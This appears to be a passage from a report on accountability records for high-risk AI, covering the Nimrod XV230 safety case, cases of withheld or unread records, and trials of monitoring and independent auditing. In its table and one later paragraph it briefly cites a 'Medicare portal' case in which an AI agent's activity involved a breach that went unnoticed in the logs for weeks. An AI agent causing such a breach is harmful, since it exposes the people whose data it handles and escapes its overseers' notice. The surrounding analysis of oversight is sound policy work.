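The clearest example of a compliance file failing comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

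Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the loss for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The fire most probably started when escaped fuel reached a very hot duct in a compartment near the wing. The danger had built up through three design changes. Engineers fitted the first hot-air duct in the late 1960s. Around 1979 they added a cooling system that drew hot air through more ducting, and around 1989 they made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature. Each change made the next one more dangerous, but nobody reassessed the combination.

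The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod that was meant to catch this. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the ministry's Nimrod team drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years, and that they treated the work as documenting that belief.

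The safety case was full of errors, and Haddon-Cave called its production "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". BAE Systems left roughly 40 per cent of the hazards open and roughly 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make the extent of this clear to its customer when it handed the work over. The safety case listed the risk of fire in the compartment where XV230's fire began, but rated it improbable and tolerable.

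Other files already contained evidence against that rating. The RAF had years of maintenance records of fuel leaks on Nimrods. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, and damaged the aircraft's structure. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call, but the ministry's engineers treated it largely as a problem with one part. A maintained trail would have linked the burst duct to the fire hazard and prompted a review of the hazard's rating.

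Haddon-Cave judged that the safety case was the best chance to prevent the accident. Using that chance required somebody to inspect a compartment that contained both fuel pipes and a hot duct, and to check the leak records before writing "improbable". It did not require anyone to predict this fire. Some allowance for hindsight is still fair, because the fatal hazard is easy to see after the fire.

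The government set up the Military Aviation Authority, an independent safety regulator, in 2010. Haddon-Cave also recommended shorter safety cases that the people who operate the aircraft write themselves and can understand. He did not ask for more documentation. The Nimrod team already had volumes of it, and the amount had helped to make the work look finished.

### Missing, withheld, unread and detached records

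| Case | What somebody had recorded | Who held it | Did it connect to design claims? | When it reached those who needed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla (AI) | Video and sensor data | Tesla, with a recoverable copy in the car | Yes, after recovery | Years later, during the lawsuit |
| Cruise (AI) | Full video and vehicle data | Cruise | Yes, and it led to a recall | After 11 days, for the DMV |
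| Horizon (not AI) | Transactions and known errors | Fujitsu | It contradicted them, but prosecutors did not compare the two | Up to 20 years later |
| Medicare portal (AI) | The agent's activity | OpenAI | Not on the public evidence | After 83 days |
| Nimrod (not AI) | Fuel leaks and a burst duct | RAF, ministry and manufacturer | No | After the aircraft was lost |

The decisive information existed somewhere in all five cases. Tesla's crash file came closest to being missing, because it wasn't where the police could look for it. These cases are a poor guide to how often information is missing, since a case becomes a public scandal partly because somebody can eventually prove what happened. With no data at all, there may be only a suspicion and no verdict. The blank fields in medical incident reports are a better guide.

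Withheld data was the main problem in the Horizon and Cruise cases. Data was also effectively withheld in the Tesla case, whatever Tesla's staff intended. More logging would have done little to help Misra or California's regulator. In each case, help came from a copy or source outside the organisation's control: a chip in the wrecked car, another government agency, or a court order for the error log. Lodging a hash with an outsider would not have made anyone hand over the records.

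Unread data calls for a different remedy, which is to assign someone to check it. Penalties for late reporting do not help until that is done. OpenAI's logs held evidence of the breach for nearly eight weeks before its staff found it, and ALARM-7 similarly went unanswered in the CV case.

Of the five cases, Nimrod is the strongest argument for a maintained trail, because it is the only one in which the missing connection between records was the central failure. A link from the burst duct to the hazard rating would have shown an engineer the contradiction almost two years before the fire. The engineer would still have needed the time and authority to ground the aircraft or shut off the duct.

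## Do continuous records make organisations more accountable?

Cases such as Nimrod and Horizon can't show whether organisations that keep better records do better on average, because that requires comparing similar organisations with and without the records. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of high-risk AI providers that maintained an audit trail with those that kept only a compliance file. The available experiments test parts of the idea, mostly on factories, drivers and small groups of engineers.

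Continuous records could help in three ways. People might behave better if they know somebody is recording them. For example, the head of product might hesitate to sign WAIVER-2. Staff might find faults sooner, as they could have done by acting on ALARM-7. And an investigator might assign responsibility more accurately by establishing who approved version 2 and what they knew. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a log that nobody opens until a lawsuit could help a court assign responsibility even if it never prevented or revealed a fault.

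### Do people behave better when somebody records them?

There is some evidence that drivers have fewer accidents when their driving is recorded. *The impact of driver monitoring with vehicle data recorders on accident occurrence*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, describes a field trial of 840 vehicles in Belgium and the Netherlands, of which 270 had a recorder. The researchers compared seven fleets that used the recorders with similar fleets that did not. The vehicles had 1,836 accidents over about 3,100 vehicle-years, and the researchers estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20 per cent on average. The effect varied with the type of transport and with how safe the fleet had been before.

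The researchers matched the fleets instead of assigning recorders at random, so other differences between the fleets may explain part of the result. Drivers also received feedback, since they had to face the evidence of their own driving. SWOV recommended further research on how best to give that feedback and how to make the effect last.

A later US trial in 315 commercial vehicles suggests that feedback from supervisors matters more than the device. Drivers who only had a light in the cab to warn them about harsh manoeuvres did not reduce their risky driving significantly more than a control group. The reduction was significantly greater than in the control group when supervisors also watched the recordings with drivers and coached them.

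In the CV case, these results apply best to the recruiter, who makes many similar decisions and could get feedback on each within days. They apply less well to the head of product, who approves a few releases a year and may not learn for months whether one caused harm. Accidents in the SWOV trial were also frequent, with more than one a year for every two vehicles, so drivers and researchers could see results quickly.

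### Factories that reported their smoke in real time

A live feed from a company to its regulator is closer to what people hope for from continuous records of AI. In *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested such a feed in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat. Devices in factory chimneys measured the soot and dust coming out and sent the readings to the state pollution regulator. A lottery decided which of 373 plants would be connected first, according to EPIC India, a research centre involved in the work.

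The regulator did not have to read everything. Each week, software listed the five plants with the worst emissions and the five with the most missing data. A plant that exceeded the limits and stayed on the list faced an escalating response:

1. After one week, it received an automatic text message and email.
2. After two, it received a letter.
3. After three, officials met its managers.
4. After four, officials visited and took their own sample from the chimney.
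5. If that sample was over the legal limit, the regulator began formal action, which could end in closure.

The regulator sent more letters and warnings, but the connected plants were not measurably cleaner. At the end, their emissions were about 20 milligrams per cubic metre below those of the control plants, against an average of 185 and a legal limit of 150. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 76 to an increase of about 37, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out a useful effect.

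Greenstone and colleagues offer several explanations. Plants in the control group were installing the same devices but not yet reporting to the regulator, and they may have cut their emissions in anticipation. Average emissions across the plants studied did fall, from 338 to 185. The other main explanation is that the regulator could not punish a plant based on the live data and still needed to take its own sample. In Bovens's terms, the forum had better information but no new consequences to impose.

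A second trial in Surat, in which every plant had a monitor, supports that explanation. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, put about half of 317 plants into a market where each had to hold permits covering its measured emissions, and left the rest under the old rules. Plants in the market could sell spare permits and faced a financial penalty if they held too few. These plants emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others. Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* reports that 99 per cent of the plants in the market complied and that the cost of controlling pollution fell by more than 10 per cent.

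Since both groups had monitors, the monitors alone can't explain the difference. The market put a price on recorded emissions and also rewarded plants for going below the old limit, so the trial doesn't show that penalties alone would have worked as well. But the market could not have worked without continuous records, because an occasional sample can't show how much a plant emitted over several weeks.

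### Changing who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence that checking can change behaviour comes from periodic audits. Plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat must submit an environmental audit every year, based on three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor until *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

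The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers made four changes together:

- They assigned an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report found.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
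- In the second year, they paid by accuracy: 52,500 rupees an audit for the more accurate half of auditors, and 40,000 or 35,000 for the rest.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when 59 per cent did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors.

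Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three changes together and added the fourth at the same plants.

This is evidence for independent checking, not for continuous recording, since the auditors still came only three times a year. It is relevant to AI because employers covered by New York's hiring law also hire their own bias auditors, and the provider in the CV case assesses itself. A second check is harder to arrange for AI than for a chimney, which two engineers can measure with the same instrument. Two auditors may disagree about what counts as fair treatment of a career break, but they could at least check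 the facts by re-running version 2 on a random sample of CVs and comparing the scores with the log.

Some doctors propose a similar check for medical AI. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that if software reports X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists should still read a random sample of those it classifies as normal. Otherwise the hospital would rely on staff to report harm, and staff seldom report harm from medical devices.

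### Do faults come to light sooner?

Frequent checks find faults sooner. If a fault is equally likely to start at any time of year, an annual review will find it after six months on average, and a monthly one after about two weeks. The benefit depends on the review measuring the right thing and on somebody acting on the result, which nobody did with ALARM-7.

Continuous records can reveal declines in an AI system's performance. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets, in which performance got worse over time in 91 per cent. The paper warns that this is not an estimate of how many medical tools will degrade. But a test result is weak evidence of how a system will perform 14 months later, even if nobody has updated the software.

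Hospitals have started to monitor their AI, but researchers have published little on how well the monitoring works. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* the Mayo Clinic's increased monitoring of its 17 deployed radiology algorithms, and note that few reports document practical experience. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) finds that many institutions use AI without a monitoring system they can sustain. Accounts of working systems are useful, but a trial of monitoring would have to compare how long similar hospitals took to notice the same kinds of fault with and without it.

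*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a suitable measure. Under its guidelines, organisations should set a target for the *mean time to detection*, the average time between the start of a problem and its discovery. A company can measure this only if its records let it work out afterwards when the problem began. It should also measure the time from detection to action, the stage at which the CV provider failed.

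### Does documentation help engineers notice problems?

The best-known experiment on AI documentation concerns an earlier stage, when engineers decide whether to use a dataset. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine-learning engineers an invented task for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs, chosen so that about 89 per cent appeared to show white people and 71 per cent men. Eleven engineers, picked at random, also received a datasheet describing the images' origins and limits.

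Each engineer explored the material for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In answer to a general question | 1 | 3 |
| When asked directly about ethics or law | 2 | 5 |
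| Never | 1 | 0 |

The result is in the expected direction, but the groups were tiny. If datasheets had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one in five such experiments. Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when bias and policing were on many people's minds.

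One engineer read the whole datasheet but jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task. The engineer then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs, saw that the answer was no, and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." An honest "no" in a file can therefore be useful, which is a reason not to let authors delete questions they can't answer.

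The experiment shows less about what engineers then do. The four who suggested replacing the dataset all had a datasheet, but Boyd found too few unprompted decisions to compare the groups properly. The engineers worked without a manager or a deadline, and the study didn't follow them back to their jobs. A datasheet also describes a dataset at one point in time, so the experiment can't show whether an audit trail that continues after release would help.

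Later research has done little to fill these gaps. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that only four of the publications it reviewed directly discussed whether a tool was effective. Researchers more often test whether people find a tool usable, which doesn't show whether using it changes the product.

### Is responsibility assigned more accurately?

None of these experiments measures whether records lead investigators to the right person or cause. The Gujarat audit trial comes closest, because the new system made it much easier to tell which plants were breaking the law. But it is easier to find out that a plant exceeded a limit than to find out why, or which manager decided to allow it.

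There is no experimental evidence of this effect for high-risk AI. No researcher appears to have given one group of investigators a maintained trail and another a compliance file, then checked which group correctly explained the same failure. The case for the effect rests on legal and accident investigations, and on the reasonable assumption that knowing the system's version and approval helps.

A fuller record could also mislead investigators about who was responsible. WAIVER-2 names the head of product, which makes that person the easiest to blame. If a sales director had promised the customer an impossible deadline in conversation, the trail would not show it. An investigator who looks only at the trail will tend to blame the people who conscientiously signed it. Interviews can remedy this, and the recorded reason, "customer deadline", at least suggests whom to interview.

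### The case against: auditing what can be audited

The accounting scholar Michael Power has argued since the 1990s that we live in an "audit society", in which organisations reshape themselves so that others can audit them. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) summarises critics' complaints that staff attend to procedures instead of purposes, bureaucracy grows in the name of efficiency, and trust in professional judgement declines. He then asks why auditing keeps spreading despite so many complaints.

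Power proposes that keeping an audit trail changes how staff see their work. To make a value such as fairness auditable, an organisation has to turn it into something staff can record. People who produce those records every day gradually come to treat them as facts about performance, even if they know how much the records leave out. They also learn to see other activities as needing a trail, so the practice spreads without anybody ordering it.

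In the CV case, the provider measured fairness as a ratio that had to be at least 0.80. After a year of monthly reports, its engineers might say that the system "is fair" when they mean that the ratio was 0.81. They might adjust the software until the ratio passes and stop asking about applicants who are disadvantaged in ways no metric covers, such as people who changed career after an illness. The Gujarat readings just below the legal limit show how a threshold can encourage people to report figures that meet it, whether or not those figures are accurate.

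Power's position is more balanced than the phrase "audit society" suggests. Power argues that an audit trail can also make a value visible in an organisation and give it practical force that it would otherwise lack. Before the provider had a ratio, perhaps nobody was responsible for fairness to people with career breaks. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power's look back at the debate, also discusses the criticism that the original work "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning that it drew on cases where the effects of auditing were already evident and so can't show how common those effects are. The 2019 model is a theory and does not test how often the harm outweighs the benefit.

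The best reply to Power is to check the metric against evidence the record-keepers don't control. Plants in Gujarat could not satisfy the independent engineers with a well-written report. For CV screening, an outsider could submit matched pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a career break, or interview a random sample of rejected applicants.

### Defensive writing

People may write records more defensively if those records could be used in court. A head of product could give the reason for a release as "release approved following appropriate consideration" instead of "customer deadline", which is harder to criticise but useless to an investigator. Staff can also move the real discussion to a phone call.

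Organisations do sometimes avoid creating records. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, the judge in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Its employees had used chats that were automatically deleted after a day, and had copied lawyers into emails to help keep them confidential. He did not sanction the company. The case doesn't show how common such behaviour is, or whether AI record-keeping duties would increase it.

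Software can protect the factual entries. If the test tool records its own result and the release tool blocks any release without it, nobody can soften the wording. Reasons are harder to protect, because staff can always fill a compulsory box with a vague sentence. A company can instead ask them which test they skipped, who asked for the date, and what would have made them stop the release. It can also count a candid entry about a known risk in the writer's favour, though this will persuade staff only if they have seen it happen.

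### Records that nobody reads

Gujarat's regulator distrusted its auditors so much that it reviewed their reports mostly as a formality. The plants went to court to abolish the audits, arguing partly that the regulator never followed up on them.

Continuous data can also go unused. CEEW, an Indian research institute, examined the emissions monitors that India requires in its most polluting industries and concluded that the data still "need to be utilised". The data also had gaps. Fewer than 7 per cent of them lasted longer than 72 hours, the point at which a plant risks an order to stop operating, but those accounted for more than 92 per cent of the missing hours. An AI regulator should therefore look first for long gaps in a log, which are few and easy to find.

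Thresholds reduce the number of records that people have to review. In Surat, the regulator needed to look at only a handful of plants each week. But a threshold can't help if nobody has the authority to act when a system crosses it, and the first Surat trial suggests that this is a more serious problem than the volume of records. Dashboards are unlikely to help a company much if its monitoring staff lack the power to suspend a release.

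### What would it cost?

Estimates of what the EU AI Act will cost vary widely, mainly because they assume different starting points. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study that the think tank CEPS led for the Commission gave a maximum of €29,277 a year for a company that was not already doing any of the work. Documentation and record-keeping made up €4,390 of that, or 15 per cent.

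The same study estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a smaller firm could pay up to €400,000, which is about the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. A medical-device manufacturer that already has such a system would pay far less, and the July 2026 amendments let more small firms use a simplified one.

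These forecasts were made before anyone had to comply, and none includes a separate price for linking the records. Shared identifiers cost far less to add when engineers first build a system than to add to ten years of old files. The larger continuing cost is probably staff time spent investigating alarms, which the provider can't avoid by buying better software. The emissions monitors in Surat cost only about $2,800 to $4,200 each.

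### The case for the periodic file

A periodic file takes less work because people update it only a few times a year. It also requires them to assess the whole system, which no single log entry does. In Boyd's experiment, 22 of the 23 engineers had raised an ethical issue by the end of the interview, including all 12 who had no datasheet. Eleven of the 22 did so only after Boyd began asking questions, and reviewers can ask similar questions at a scheduled review.

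Outsiders also find a short document easier to use. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues tested 235 people using two invented supermarket systems, one for paying by face recognition and one for reading number plates. Each person read a full impact assessment report on one system and a brief illustrated card on the other, then wrote an email arguing for or against its use. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

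| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The scores measure how specific and well argued the emails were, not whether the writers reached the right decision. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex choice. Bogucka and colleagues also compared two kinds of snapshot and did not test a file against an audit trail. But if compliance experts struggle with a report they can read in ten minutes, a rejected applicant will learn little from an export of 40,000 log entries.

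For a system that rarely changes and can do little harm between reviews, a periodic file that an independent person checks may be better than a continuous record. The Gujarat audits measurably reduced pollution with three visits a year. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lets organisations choose between real-time, periodic and event-triggered monitoring according to risk. The CV provider could take a middle course and review its file every year and whenever it ships an update, which would have caught the missing ratio test in month 9.

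### When are continuous records worth having?

The four larger trials differ in what people recorded, who looked at it and what could happen next.

| Trial | Record | Who used it | What could follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle recorders (SWOV) | Continuous | Drivers, through feedback | Correction of their driving | About 20% fewer accidents |
| First Surat trial (Greenstone and colleagues) | Continuous | Regulator | Warnings, then a separate sample | No detectable difference |
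| Surat market (Greenstone and colleagues) | Continuous in both groups | Regulator and permit market | A cost for each unit of pollution | Emissions 20–30% lower |
| Gujarat audits (Duflo and colleagues) | Three visits a year | Assigned auditors, with repeat readings | Fines or closure | False reports down 80%; less pollution |

Consequences seem to matter more than how often records are made. These consequences need not be punishments, since the drivers improved with feedback. In the Surat market, continuous records were essential because the consequence depended on a running total. AI systems are similar when harm shows up only across many decisions, as with the selection ratio, or when the product changes between reviews.

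The second condition is that the people who read the records are independent. The CV provider could pay into a fund from which an outside body hires the reviewer. The reviewer would re-run a random sample of rankings and report to the employer and the regulator as well as the provider. A reviewer whom the head of product can replace has the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat had under the old system.

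The provider also has to set its thresholds, and the response to each, before it sees the results. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, so that a modest decline triggers an investigation and a dangerous one suspends the system. In the CV case, a ratio below 0.80 might require an explanation within five days, and two batches in a row below 0.70 might require returning every employer to version 1. Thresholds need adjusting as systems change, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* advises doing so regularly and after major updates. Someone other than the product team should approve each adjustment, and the old threshold should stay in the audit trail, because otherwise the provider could pass every test by loosening its thresholds.
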